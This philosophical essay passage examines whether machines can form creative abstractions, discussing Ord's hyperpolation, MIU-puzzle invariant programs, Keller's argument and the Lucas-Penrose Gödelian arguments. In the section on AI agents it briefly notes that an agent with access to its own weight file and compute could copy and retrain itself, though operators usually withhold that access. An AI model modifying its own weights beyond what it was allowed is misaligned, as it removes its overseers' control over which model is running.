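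Terry Dartnall's 1993 symposium paper, *AI, Creativity, Representational Redescription, Intentionality, Mental Life*, builds a theory of creativity on this idea. It distinguishes people who merely follow rules from people who can also state them. For someone who merely follows the rules of Euclid's geometry, the angles of a triangle must add up to 180°. Someone who can state the rules can see that only the conditional is necessary: *if* these axioms hold, the angles add up to 180°. That person can then question the axioms themselves. This sense of "abstraction" fits premise 1 best because it explains how abstraction could open the rules to change. It also explains where the list comes from when somebody drops a condition.

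Dartnall cites evidence from children's drawings. Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw a "funny man". Those aged four to six, who could already draw ordinary people, managed only small changes such as a square head. When she asked for a man with two heads, they commonly drew a man, added a second head and then drew a second body with legs. They seemed stuck in a fixed routine. Children aged eight to ten drew centaurs, and people with hands on the ends of their legs.

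Later research makes this explanation doubtful. Sosic, Panesi and Morra (2024), in *Children's representation of specialized skilled movements*, point out that the order of the strokes varies greatly when someone repeats a drawing, so there may be no fixed routine to be stuck in. Pre-school children are also somewhat flexible. Sosic and colleagues favour explanations that involve working memory. To draw somebody picking something up from the ground, a child must keep in mind the usual figure, the bent posture and a way to turn one into the other. *Children's Mental Models of Prenatal Development* cites findings on both sides, so the question may not be fully settled. Adults may still become more creative by making their skills explicit, but the drawings are poor evidence for this.

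Dartnall did not think that redescription was beyond machines. He asked AI researchers to try to implement it, and suggested that if they succeeded, machines might become more creative than people.

### Generalising into a new dimension

In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord describes mathematically what it means to go beyond everything one has seen. Suppose we know the value of a function at certain points and want to estimate it at a new one. A *convex combination* of the known points is a weighted sum in which every weight is between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1. An *affine combination* also has weights that add up to 1, but they may be negative or greater than 1. The convex hull is the set of all convex combinations, and the affine hull is the set of all affine combinations. For two points, the convex hull is the line segment between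 them and the affine hull is the whole line through them.

Ord uses the two hulls to divide generalisation into three kinds. The examples in this table assume that we know the function at A = (0, 20) and B = (10, 20).

| Kind | Where the new point lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | In the convex hull | (5, 20) = ½A + ½B |
| Extrapolation | In the affine hull but outside the convex hull | (15, 20) = −½A + 1½B |
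| Hyperpolation | Outside both hulls | (5, 0) |

No affine combination of A and B gives (5, 0), because both points have 20 as their second coordinate, and so does any combination whose weights add up to 1. Ord's main example shows how one could still make a reasonable estimate of the function at (5, 0), even though every known point lies on a single line that misses it.

Imagine that scientists have measured a wavy curve and found that it fits the formula

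f(x) = cos√(x² + 400).

The curve has crests wherever the square root is a multiple of 2π. The first four to the right of zero are at about 15.22, 24.23, 31.96 and 39.17. The gaps between them are 9.01, 7.73 and 7.21, and they keep shrinking towards 2π, which is about 6.28. The formula is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the gaps shrink or where the 400 comes from.

Now write 400 as 20² and replace the 20 with a variable:

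f(x, y) = cos√(x² + y²).

By Pythagoras's theorem, √(x² + y²) is the distance *r* from the point (0, 0), so the formula is cos *r*. It describes circular ripples, like those a pebble makes in a pond, with rings 2π apart. The original curve is a slice through these ripples along the line y = 20. The gaps between its crests are uneven only because that line misses the centre and so crosses the inner rings at a slant.

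The whole pattern is therefore simpler than the slice. To describe the slice, you have to describe the ripples and also say how far the cut is from the centre, which the 400 specifies. Ord's more familiar example is the curved patch of light that a lamp casts on a wall. The patch's edge is a hyperbola, but it is easier to think of the patch as a slice through a cone of light that fills the room.

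The measurements do not prove that the ripples are there, because a curve that repeats unchanged for every value of *y* would fit them equally well. That alternative gives about 0.41 at the centre (the cosine of 20), whereas the ripples give 1. Ord prefers the ripples because they are simpler. He conjectures that they are the best way to extend the curve, apart from a possible mirror image, but admits that a definite answer would require a full theory of mathematical simplicity. The same problem affects interpolation and extrapolation, since infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points.

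Ord's example combines several senses of "abstraction". It involves dropping the condition that *y* is 20 and finding an invariant, since the height of the ripples does not depend on the direction from the centre.

In 2024 Ord thought that AI systems were bad at hyperpolation and that this limited their creativity. They could blend existing works or exaggerate a style, he wrote, but had not clearly shown the originality of Duchamp's *Fountain* or the Beatles' *Sgt. Pepper*. He found it suggestive that general-purpose models had apparently not produced any new results in mathematics or science. Such models have since produced many in mathematics, so his view is now mainly of historical interest. He also noted that some models could already turn a photograph into a short film, an exception because it extends a single moment into the dimension of time. They had learned to do this from examples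 of exactly that step.

Jeffrey Heninger (2024), in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, objects that most of Ord's examples supply the extra dimension, whereas a real inventor does not know beforehand what it should be. In the photograph example, everyone knows that the missing dimension is time. But someone proving theorems in Euclidean geometry has no such hint that there might be a hyperbolic geometry.

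The objection is a good one, but it applies only partly to the ripples. The 400 in the formula is a visible constant, so someone could find the missing dimension without any hint by trying to replace each constant with a variable, which Ord lists as one way to hyperpolate. But this method works only on constants that appear in the formula. Euclid's axioms do not mention curvature, so Riemann was not replacing a constant in them when he let the curvature of space vary. People need the concept of curvature before they can notice that Euclid's plane has none. In such cases the hard part is finding the dimension, and Ord's definitions do not explain how people do that.

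### Is abstraction systematic?

Someone who defends premise 1 will probably want to call creative abstraction systematic, because otherwise it would be hard to distinguish from luck. People who find new rules would then resemble Karl Sims's program, which made wild changes to its pictures and left a person to choose among them. But it is hard to see why we should call creative abstraction systematic unless it follows a method, and if we can describe that method, we might be able to program it.

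People can describe a method without making it precise enough to program. "Drop the axiom whose loss would be most fruitful" describes a method of sorts, but a computer could not carry it out until somebody explained how to judge fruitfulness. So a describable method gives us only a reason to try programming it. Such attempts have sometimes succeeded. Gentner's systematicity principle gives "systematic" a precise meaning, and researchers have built a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, on her theory. However, her rules apply to descriptions in which someone has already separated objects, attributes and relations, and a defender of the view that AI cannot reproduce human creativity could say that the creative work lies in producing those descriptions.

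The regularity may be visible only afterwards. Historians can explain why it made sense to give up the parallel postulate, even though no method would have led Bolyai to do it. But this doesn't distinguish people from machines. If order that appears only in retrospect is enough to make human abstraction systematic, it is enough to make Copycat's systematic too. Hofstadter and Mitchell write that after a run of Copycat, an observer can describe what happened as a coherent drive towards a goal, although nothing in the program had planned it. They compare this to a basketball game, in which commentators explain a basket as a neat sequence of passes although every player on the court influenced it.

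A better response to the dilemma is that creative abstraction is a skill nobody can put into words. Riding a bicycle is such a skill for most people, and it isn't luck. The defender can then reject the assumption that whatever is systematic must follow a method we can describe. This fits Kant's view that a genius cannot explain how the work came about. It is also compatible with the idea that abstraction consists in making one's skills explicit, because a person might be able to state the rules of a style without being able to say how they extracted them.

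But machines can also have skills that nobody has put into words. One of Dartnall's examples is NETtalk, an early neural network that learned to pronounce English text. No one gave it the rules it ended up with, and it could not report them. Researchers had to analyse its internal states to find out what those states represented. Programmers did not write down the skills of today's far larger language models either. So even if no one can ever state how people form abstractions, a machine might still learn to form them from examples.

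The defender could say that no computation can produce the skill, whether by following written rules or by learning. Human abstraction would then be systematic and still out of reach of machines. But premise 1 does not support this claim about what computation can do. Support would have to come from the other two premises, or from an independent argument that human thinking is not a computation.

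### A poem as a hard case

Even if abstraction explains how people change rules, it may not explain all creativity of the highest kind. Poetry is a good test because much of its value seems to lie in particular things. In *Human versus artificial creativity* (2025), Keith Holyoak, a published poet and a psychologist who studies analogy, compares one of his own poems with one by OpenAI's GPT-5.

Holyoak's poem began with a television drama in which a dying prince speaks of searching the ashes of his mistakes for specks of happiness. Holyoak was 75, his house had recently burned down, and he had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins of his town. Within minutes he had decided to write a poem called "The Sifter", about searching one's memories in old age, but then he was stuck for months. He liked to write in rhyme and metre, and he couldn't see how scattered memories could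 credibly belong to a carefully rhymed pattern. In Sweden he saw sea grass swaying under the water, which later reminded him of the classical Chinese poetry he had translated. He decided to use rhymed stanzas for the general theme and short, bare lines for the memories, and finished the poem a few weeks later.

He gave GPT-5 the prince's words and asked for a poem of the same length, 18 lines. It took less than a minute to write one, in rhyming couplets with a single speaker. Two expert readers compared the poems without knowing which was which, and both correctly identified GPT-5's. The younger reader found it bland. The older one called it "a closed system of platitudes that are somewhat abstract and general", and thought the human poet paid more attention to the physical world.

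This is very weak evidence about machines in general. The study compared one poem by a human with one by a model, and the poet had months to revise his while the model had a single attempt. Holyoak chose the two readers, who knew that one of the poems was by an AI, so there was a one-in-four chance that both would be right by guessing. He also cites research in which non-expert readers preferred simpler, AI-generated poems. The study is more useful as a detailed account of how someone wrote a poem.

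That account includes some abstraction. The title is based on an analogy between searching ruins and searching memories. Holyoak got unstuck by dropping the condition that a poem should have one form throughout, a small change, since many poets had mixed forms before. But the poem also depends on details that did not come from abstraction. One of its memories is of his newborn son looking straight at him, and replacing that memory with a more general statement about parents and children would make the poem worse.

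The older reader's remark might suggest that abstraction actually does harm in poetry. I think that would be a mistake.

"Abstract" in that remark means vague, but a higher-level abstraction can be exact, as "not a multiple of 3" is. The poem does suggest that being general is not enough to make a work good, and that some of the best things in a work may not be general.

A defender of premise 1 could try to count the particulars as abstraction too. Dartnall describes art that keeps to its genre but expresses feelings the artist had not expressed before, even if other people had, and he treats this as redescription. In his example, D. H. Lawrence came to understand and revise his attitude to his parents by writing *Sons and Lovers*. Holyoak's poem would qualify by that standard, and Holyoak does say that writing poetry helps him understand himself. But an honest diary entry would also qualify.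 If putting a feeling into words is enough for abstraction, premise 1 is no longer specifically about the ability to see a system's rules and change them.

Holyoak himself attributes the human advantage to emotion and authenticity rather than abstraction. He compares art to a footprint, which has to come from a foot, however good an imitation might look. On that view, a machine's poem would be a fake even if it matched his word for word and the machine formed abstractions better than any person.

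## Whether a computer is confined to one formal system

Premise 2 of the argument from abstraction is that a machine always works inside a fixed formal system. Whether this is true depends on which system we mean. The rules that a computer's hardware follows are fixed, but they can differ from the rules of the subject the computer is working on.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Babbage designed but never completed, could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* reproduces the longer passage, in which she adds that it "has no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". She meant that we have to supply the operations, not that we must already know the answers. In the same set of notes, she points out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had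 worked out, provided that somebody knew the series of operations.

Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's lack of evidence that machines could originate anything did not show that they couldn't. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, meaning that with enough storage and speed and the right program, it could mimic any other digital computer. So if any digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have done so too under those conditions.

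Some people restate Lovelace's point as the claim that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He thought people who deny this wrongly assume that whoever knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. His reply answers the claim about surprise well, but it is weaker against Lovelace herself, because she had already allowed that perhaps nobody would know the result beforehand.

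His discussion of learning machines comes closer to her actual claim. A teacher who trains a machine with rewards and punishments changes how it responds, and may be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The operations then no longer come from us in any ordinary sense. Turing saw that it sounds paradoxical for a machine's rules to change, since they should describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules that change are less ambitious ones, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", and compared the situation to the Constitution of the United States, which stays the same while Congress passes and repeals laws.

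### Two levels of rules

The main objection to premise 2 generalises Turing's answer. A processor, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, follows fixed rules for operations such as adding two numbers or copying a number from one place to another, which are different from the rules of chess, harmony or geometry. Turing distinguishes an "error of functioning", in which a fault makes a machine depart from its design, from an "error of conclusion", in which the machine's output is false. A machine with no fault could still type "0 = 1". It would be breaking the rules of arithmetic while following every rule of its hardware, so always following the hardware's rules does not confine it to the rules of arithmetic.

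*Towards Artificial Creativity* (Elton, 1993) describes a neural network simulated on an ordinary computer. The programmer who wrote the simulator can find all its rules in the program listing, and they never change. The person training the network is interested in how it responds to examples, and the rules for that change with each round of training. Both descriptions of the machine are correct. The two people would disagree about the effect of resetting it, because a reset leaves the simulator unchanged but destroys the trained network.

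Fernandez (2025), in *Emerging Ideas*, asks how a creative result could be independent of rules if an algorithm consists only of rules. Fernandez's answer draws partly on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. Whether a cell is on at the next step depends only on its present state and how many of its neighbours are on. Yet some patterns travel across the grid, although no rule describes patterns or travel. Fernandez concludes that a result can depend on rules and still be distinct from them. This is right, but it is not enough to refute premise 2, because a travelling pattern does not reason about the grid's rules. A better counterexample would be a program whose subject is a set of rules.

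### A program that finds the invariant

Suppose we write a program that receives the MIU rules, the starting string MI and the target MU. For each letter, it works out how the rules change that letter's count. The rules leave the count of I unchanged, double it or subtract 3 from it. The program then takes a divisor, starting with 2, and calculates which remainders a letter's count can have under the rules. If the target's remainder is not among them, the program prints "unreachable" and stops. Otherwise it tries the next letter and, after the last letter, the next divisor.

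| Divisor | Letter | Remainder for MI | Remainders the rules can lead to | Remainder for MU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | M | 1 | 1 | 1 | Continue |
| 2 | I | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | Continue |
| 2 | U | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | Continue |
| 3 | M | 1 | 1 | 1 | Continue |
| 3 | I | 1 | 1, 2 | 0 | Unreachable |

The last row repeats the earlier proof that doubling and subtracting 3 never lead from a remainder of 1 to a remainder of 0. Each check finishes because each divisor has only finitely many remainders, whereas a search through the MIU strings would go on forever. If we add a rule that deletes II, MU becomes reachable. The program can then get from a remainder of 2 to 0, so it correctly no longer prints "unreachable".

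Without deriving any strings, the program reaches a conclusion about every string the rules could produce. It has therefore stepped outside the MIU system, although its own instructions did not change.

*Porous Invariants* (Lefaucheux, Ouaknine and colleagues, 2021) presents a much more capable program of this type, called POROUS. It takes a starting number, a target and some operations such as "double" and "subtract 3". If the target is unreachable, POROUS finds an invariant that rules it out and prints a proof. On 8,128 randomly generated problems, it always settled whether the target was reachable, and it took about a fifth of a second on average to build the invariant. Lefaucheux and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must still translate the MU puzzle into operations on a number.

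Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HornStr*, removed much of that step. They gave their program the four rules as rules about strings, with no suggestion that it should count anything. The program searches for a finite automaton, a simple device that reads a string letter by letter, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. The automaton must accept MI, reject MU, and accept every string the rules can make from a string it accepts. The first candidate has one state and accepts everything. When a candidate fails, the program records a counterexample and looks for an automaton that avoids the mistake, adding a state if none of the current size will do. After 11 seconds it found an automaton with three states, exactly the number needed to track a remainder on division by 3.

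### Who supplied the outer system?

A defender of premise 2 can correctly reply that these programs left the MIU system only because programmers had given them a larger system to work in. In the small program above, the programmer chose letters, counts and remainders. Jiang and colleagues supplied less, but they wrote out the rules by hand in a suitable format and decided that the answer should be a finite automaton.

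People did not invent their own outer systems either. A player who solves the MU puzzle relies on whole numbers, multiples and a way of reasoning about all derivations at once. Earlier generations developed these ideas over thousands of years, and the brain that can learn them is a product of evolution. Turing asks who can be certain that their original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". If a program that relies on a supplied system has not really stepped outside the MIU rules, the player has not done so either.

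The defender could say that the player can leave the supplied system and the program cannot. In a game that starts with MI and whose only rule lets you add an I at the end, nobody can reach the string M, because the strings only get longer. But adding 1 repeatedly produces every remainder, whatever the divisor, so the small program would search forever, while a person would see the answer at once. POROUS can deal with this game because it also uses invariants such as "at least 1". But it has limits too, because Lefaucheux and colleagues prove that when enough numbers change together, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an invariant of their kind exists. The defender may suspect that every program has some limit that only someone outside it can see past.

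### Keller's argument

In *Creativistic Philosophy* (2025), a series of essays, Andreas Keller develops this suspicion into a general argument. It concerns yes-or-no questions about whole numbers that a program can answer correctly for every number. Suppose a program generates an endless list of such questions, beginning like this:

| Question | Answer for 1 | Answer for 2 | Answer for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
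| 1. Is it even? | **no** | yes | no |
| 2. Is it greater than 1? | no | **yes** | yes |
| 3. Is it a square? | yes | no | **no** |
| New question | yes | no | yes |

We get the new question by going down the diagonal, shown in bold, and reversing each answer. The new question differs from question 1 in its answer for 1, from question 2 in its answer for 2, and so on, so it cannot be on the list. A program can still answer it. Keller explains that we can add it to the list and then repeat the procedure as often as we like.

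The argument then goes roughly as follows.

1. To extend a program in this way, something must refer to the program as a whole.
2. A program cannot refer to itself as a whole.
3. So a program cannot extend or modify itself, and what it can compute is fixed from the start.
4. People seem able to step outside any formal description of what they are doing.
5. So people seem to have an ability that no program has.

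Keller compares a program to tourists at a viewpoint, who can see the landscape but would have to climb higher to see the viewpoint itself. He concludes that AI systems cannot change or develop themselves.

### A program that has its own text

Step 2 is false as it stands, as a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows. The easiest way to understand it is through a program that prints itself. Here is one in English:

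> Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write exactly the text above, including the part that told them what to do. The instruction uses the quoted words twice, once as an instruction and once as a quotation. This avoids an infinite regress, in which the text would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on.

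A program can reconstruct its own text by the same method and then do something other than print it, such as count its letters, change a line or run the altered version. By Kleene's recursion theorem, for any operation a computer can perform on a program's text, there is a program that performs it on its own text. More precisely, if *f* is any computable operation that takes the text of a program and an input *x*, there is a program *e* that, for every *x*, gives the same result as *f* applied to the text of *e* and *x*.

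So a program that generates a list of questions can also write a program for the new question that its list leaves out, but it cannot put that question on the same list. If the new question were number 50, its answer for 50 would have to be the opposite of itself. The limit comes from this contradiction, not from an inability to refer to oneself. It applies to people too, since no mathematician could write a list of questions that included the one obtained by reversing that list's own diagonal.

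However, a single fixed program can carry out the whole procedure Keller describes, adding the new question to a copy of the list, doing the same to the longer list, and continuing indefinitely. All the questions it ever produces form a still larger list, which also leaves out a question. Another program could add that question, just as a person could. To distinguish people from programs, Keller would need to show that no program could produce everything people can.

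Keller calls this the Creativity Hypothesis and assumes it in the rest of the series, without claiming to have proved it. He argues that humans would otherwise have systematic blind spots, that our knowledge keeps developing, and that attempts to make the humanities and social sciences exact have failed or only partly succeeded. These reasons are weak. We would not expect to notice our own blind spots. Knowledge would also grow in a program that kept receiving new information, and a society might be too complicated for an exact theory even if each member were a computer.

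### Programs that change and programs that take in something new

Keller could give up step 2 and still claim that what a program can compute is fixed from the start. Self-modifying programs seem to contradict this. An ordinary computer can hold instructions and data in the same memory, so a program can overwrite its own instructions. Turing expected that machines would soon observe the results of their own behaviour and alter their programs to achieve some purpose better.

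The defender can correctly say that such a program is only data and that the processor's fixed rules determine every alteration. But those rules let the processor run any program that fits in its memory, whether that program derives MIU strings, proves things about them or invents a different game. Being confined to this system therefore means little more than being a computer.

The claim that everything is fixed from the start is even harder to defend when a computer receives new input. Keller took his argument from Ammon's *Informal Physical Reasoning Processes* (2016), which contains a more technical version. Ammon describes a "creative system" that perceives an existing program and responds with a result missing from that program's output. He proves that no program can generate everything such a system produces. If one did, the system could perceive it and produce a result missing from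 the program's output.

But a very simple machine can defeat prediction in the same way. Imagine a device that takes your prediction of whether it will print 0 or 1, then prints the other number. Every prediction you give it will be wrong because its output depends on what you tell it, yet it follows a single fixed rule and nobody would call it creative. Ammon himself allows that a computer with a camera could perceive a program and start another program in response. His theorem shows that a program running on its own differs from a system that responds to the world. A computer can be either, so the theorem gives no reason to think that machines cannot do what people do here.

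### What is fixed in an AI agent

Today's AI agents constantly respond to the world. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps and can use other software. Some parts of an agent change much faster than others.

| Part | What it is | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | The hardware that carries out the calculations | When people replace it |
| Weights | Numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds to text | In further training, but usually not during a task |
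| Context | The text the model is working from, including its instructions and its own earlier output | At every step |
| Memory | Notes and files that the agent can save and read later | Whenever the agent writes to it |
| Tools | Programs that the agent can run, such as a search engine or proof checker | When people add one or the agent writes one |

During a task, the weights are the most plausible candidate for the fixed system in premise 2. They limit what an agent can do, sometimes severely, but don't confine it to the rules of one subject. With the same weights, an agent can derive MIU strings, explain why MU can't be derived, and start again when the user changes a rule. It can also write the remainder-testing program described above, run it, and use the result in its next step.

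Logic also does not prevent an agent from changing its own weights. The weights are stored in a file, and an agent with access to that file and enough computing power can copy it, train the copy on new examples and run the new version. Many agents cannot do this because the companies that operate them do not give them access to the weights. Being able to retrain itself does not show that an agent's new version would be any better, or would have formed a concept that the old one lacked.

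### Whether brains are confined in the same way

The defender may insist that all of this still happens under fixed rules, since the hardware works the same way before and after training. But Elton remarks that brains, like AI systems, have some low level at which a fixed set of rules explains what they do. Bolyai's neurons, for example, presumably obeyed the ordinary laws of physics when he gave up the parallel postulate.

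Turing discusses an argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. A driver who stops at red lights and goes at green ones may one day see both at once. Turing accepts that nobody could write rules for every such case. But he distinguishes "rules of conduct", which a person can consciously follow, from "laws of behaviour", which are laws of nature as they apply to the human body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People could lack complete rules of conduct and still be governed by complete laws of behaviour. Failing to find such laws would not show that there are none. Turing had, for example, written a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to a new number.

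A defender of premise 2 therefore has to choose what "working inside a fixed formal system" means. If it means that fixed laws govern every step, brains probably do it too, so the premise would not explain why people could form abstractions that machines cannot. If it means that a computer cannot reason about the rules of the subject it is working on, or change them, the premise is false.

To avoid this choice, the defender could claim that the brain obeys physical laws that a computer could not follow. Turing considers a related objection, that the nervous system is continuous, so a tiny difference in one nerve impulse can have large effects, whereas a digital computer works in separate steps. He replies that a digital computer could still give the right sort of answers, even if it could not predict exactly what a continuous machine would do. This reply concerns only outputs, so it leaves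 open whether the process would be the same. But to use a difference in process, the defender would have to show that something in the brain's physics makes new abstractions possible in a way that no computer could match. Neither Keller nor Ammon identifies such a thing. Ammon relies on the physical process of perception, and by his own account a camera is enough for that.

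## Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds can always step outside

Some philosophers have tried to prove that people can do something no computer can, using a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Roughly, every consistent formal system for arithmetic fails to prove some arithmetical truth. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that people can still recognize that truth, so people are not machines. If they are right, premise 2 of the argument from abstraction describes a real difference between computers and brains.

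### What Gödel proved

Here is the theorem, roughly as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives it, with an improvement that J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936. If a formal system is consistent and can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic, its language contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. The theorem has three conditions:

- A mechanical procedure can check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules.
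- The system never proves both a statement and its negation.
- It can handle both addition and multiplication of whole numbers. Seven simple axioms are enough.

Many systems don't meet these conditions. The MIU system is far too weak, and arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has no gaps of this kind. Alfred Tarski showed that a standard formal version of Euclid's geometry has none either. So Bolyai was not filling a gap that Gödel's theorem guarantees when he gave up the parallel postulate, and his example shows that a system can be worth changing even if it settles every question in its own language.

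Gödel's first step was to turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. We can do the same with the MIU system by writing 1 for M, 2 for I and 3 for U. MI becomes 12, and the rule that adds a U after a final I becomes "multiply by ten and add 3", which turns 12 into 123. The MU puzzle is then to determine whether certain operations on numbers lead from 12 to 13. Gödel gave a number to every formula and proof of a system that can do arithmetic, so that the system's own language could express questions about what the system proves.

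He then needed a sentence about its own number. He got one by a trick much like the one that lets a program print itself:

1. Let D(*y*) be the formula "There is no proof of the sentence you get by putting the number *y* into formula number *y*."
2. D has a number too. Call it *d*.
3. Put *d* into D, and call the resulting sentence G. It means "There is no proof of the sentence you get by putting *d* into formula number *d*."
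4. But that sentence is G. So G means "There is no proof of G" (in this system).

Suppose the system did prove G. The proof would have a number, and the system could confirm by calculation that this was the number of a proof of G. It would then have proved that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So if the system is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true. (To show that the system can't disprove G either, Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. Rosser avoided it by using a more complicated sentence.)

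Much of this reasoning can be formalized within the system, which can prove the statement "If this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it was consistent, it could deduce G, which a consistent system cannot do. This gives Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent system with slightly more arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues roughly as follows.

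1. A machine has a definite number of starting assumptions and types of operation, so we can write down a formal system that proves exactly what the machine can produce as true.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, this system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A human mind can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. So for any such machine, there is something that a mind can do and the machine cannot.
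5. So no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas allows the machine to choose at random between permitted steps. He also grants that machines may outdo people in most other respects, because his conclusion requires only one difference between minds and machines. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent first specifies a machine and Lucas then finds its Gödel sentence. If the opponent adds that sentence to the machine, the new machine has a different Gödel sentence. Lucas concludes that "the mind always has the last word" because he can find the new sentence too.

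If this argument worked, it would show that some human insight is not mechanical, but not that abstraction makes the difference. A Gödel sentence introduces no new concept, since it is a statement about whole numbers in the system's own symbols, and adding it as an axiom leaves all the old axioms in place. Riemann's move from Euclid's plane to curved space required new concepts and changes to the old axioms.

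### Penrose's argument

Penrose defended a version of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and a more elaborate one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In a reply to critics of the second book, Penrose (1996) restates the basic conclusion, which is that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. A sound algorithm is one that yields only truths. This leaves open that they use an algorithm without being able to know that it is sound, so Penrose adds a further argument, which runs roughly like this:

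1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all the methods of proof available to me ("I am F", for short).
2. I trust my methods, so on this supposition F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the added assumption "I am F".
3. So, on this supposition, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But I have just reached that sentence using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F, which are all that F′ contains.
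6. So I am not F, whatever system F may be.

Penrose's view of mathematics fits premise 1 better than Lucas's does. He holds that mathematicians perceive "the abstract idea underlying a line of proof" and then try to express it in symbols, which matter much less. He also thinks the brain must use physical processes that no computer could simulate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains that he looks for these processes in quantum effects in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, and that critics doubt such effects could influence how neurons behave. Without his Gödelian argument, there is little reason to expect that computers couldn't simulate the brain's physics.

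### Knowing that a system is consistent

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the main objection to Lucas's argument in conversation before Lucas's paper appeared. Gödel showed only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To do better than the machine, a person must know that the system is consistent.

People have been wrong about whether a formal system is consistent. Gottlob Frege thought his formal theory of numbers was sound until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it in the early 1900s. An inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, including its Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. Anyone who had applied Lucas's method to Frege's system before Russell's discovery would have declared that false sentence plainly true.

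Lucas replies that human inconsistencies are mistakes, not "set policies". People withdraw a contradiction when they notice one, whereas an inconsistent formal system would prove anything. He adds that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. This is a fair answer to the claim that people are simply inconsistent machines. But having to assume we are consistent doesn't mean we know it, and resolving to remove contradictions doesn't guarantee that none are left.

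Putnam's later review, *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose* (Putnam, 1995), identifies a further confusion. Many people believe the short English sentence "The methods mathematicians use are consistent." But if those methods amount to a program, Gödel's theorem is about a different statement, an enormously complicated one about numbers. Putnam imagines a program as long as the New York telephone book that produces exactly the proofs an ideal mathematician could give. We might be able to justify every rule we knowingly use and still be unable to tell from the code that this program used only those rules.

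Mathematicians also change their minds. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake in it until 1890. Penrose says that only what mathematicians can establish in principle matters, since they can correct their errors. Putnam answers that a program simulating people who correct themselves would also have to be able to revise its conclusions, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs.

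Penrose restricts his argument to statements that a particular computation will never stop. A very simple program can be right about all such statements in the long run, which no consistent formal system can be. It begins by accepting them all, runs all the computations side by side, and withdraws a statement when its computation stops. It eventually withdraws every false statement and never withdraws a true one. However, it cannot determine at any given moment which of the remaining statements it will later withdraw. Penrose could object that mathematicians want certainty, but then he needs to show that they have it.

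Chalmers (1995) argues in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that we can't be certain of our own soundness. His argument uses the sentence S, "I do not believe S". Someone who is certain of being sound, and who knows what they believe, can reason as follows. If I believed S, I would know that I believed it, so I would also believe that S was false. I am sound, so that can't happen. Therefore I don't believe S, so S is true. But now I believe S, which is a contradiction. It arises without assuming that the thinker is a computer. Chalmers concludes that Penrose's argument is wrong to assume that we know we are sound, so the contradiction it reaches gives no reason to deny that we are the formal system F.

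Penrose replies that the paradox disappears if the thinker's official conclusions are limited to statements about computations that never stop, since S is not one of these. He describes an imaginary thinker who gives the right answer about every such statement, and the example does show that such a thinker can believe in its own soundness without contradiction. But Penrose stipulates that this thinker is always right. His argument requires human mathematicians to know that they are always right about such statements, and nobody can establish that by stipulating it.

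### Not knowing which machine one is

Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a paper that first appeared in 1967, tries to find out what does follow from Gödel's theorems. Its author, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, derives a contradiction from three assumptions about a machine W:

- I can prove that W has enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems to apply.
- I can prove that everything W proves is something I can prove.
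- W can prove everything I can prove.

The derivation also assumes that I can prove only truths. My theorems are then consistent, and since I have just given an argument for this, I can prove it. By the second assumption, I can then prove that W is consistent, and by the third, W can prove its own consistency. But by Gödel's second theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Since I can prove everything W proves, I would be inconsistent too.

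So the three assumptions cannot all be true. Lucas rejects the third, but Benacerraf points out that we could just as well reject one of the others. He writes, "If I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one." A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. A person might be a machine whose program is too complicated for them to recognise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas later answered that other mathematicians and computers could help to work out the Gödel sentence. That doesn't really resolve the difficulty, because writing out the sentence is mechanical once we have the program. The helpers would also have to establish that the program was consistent.

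Chalmers allows that brain science might tell us which machine we are, but notes that we would then be using information from outside. If a system F learned from experiments that it was F, it might come to accept its own Gödel sentence without contradiction, because F could not have proved the sentence with its own resources alone.

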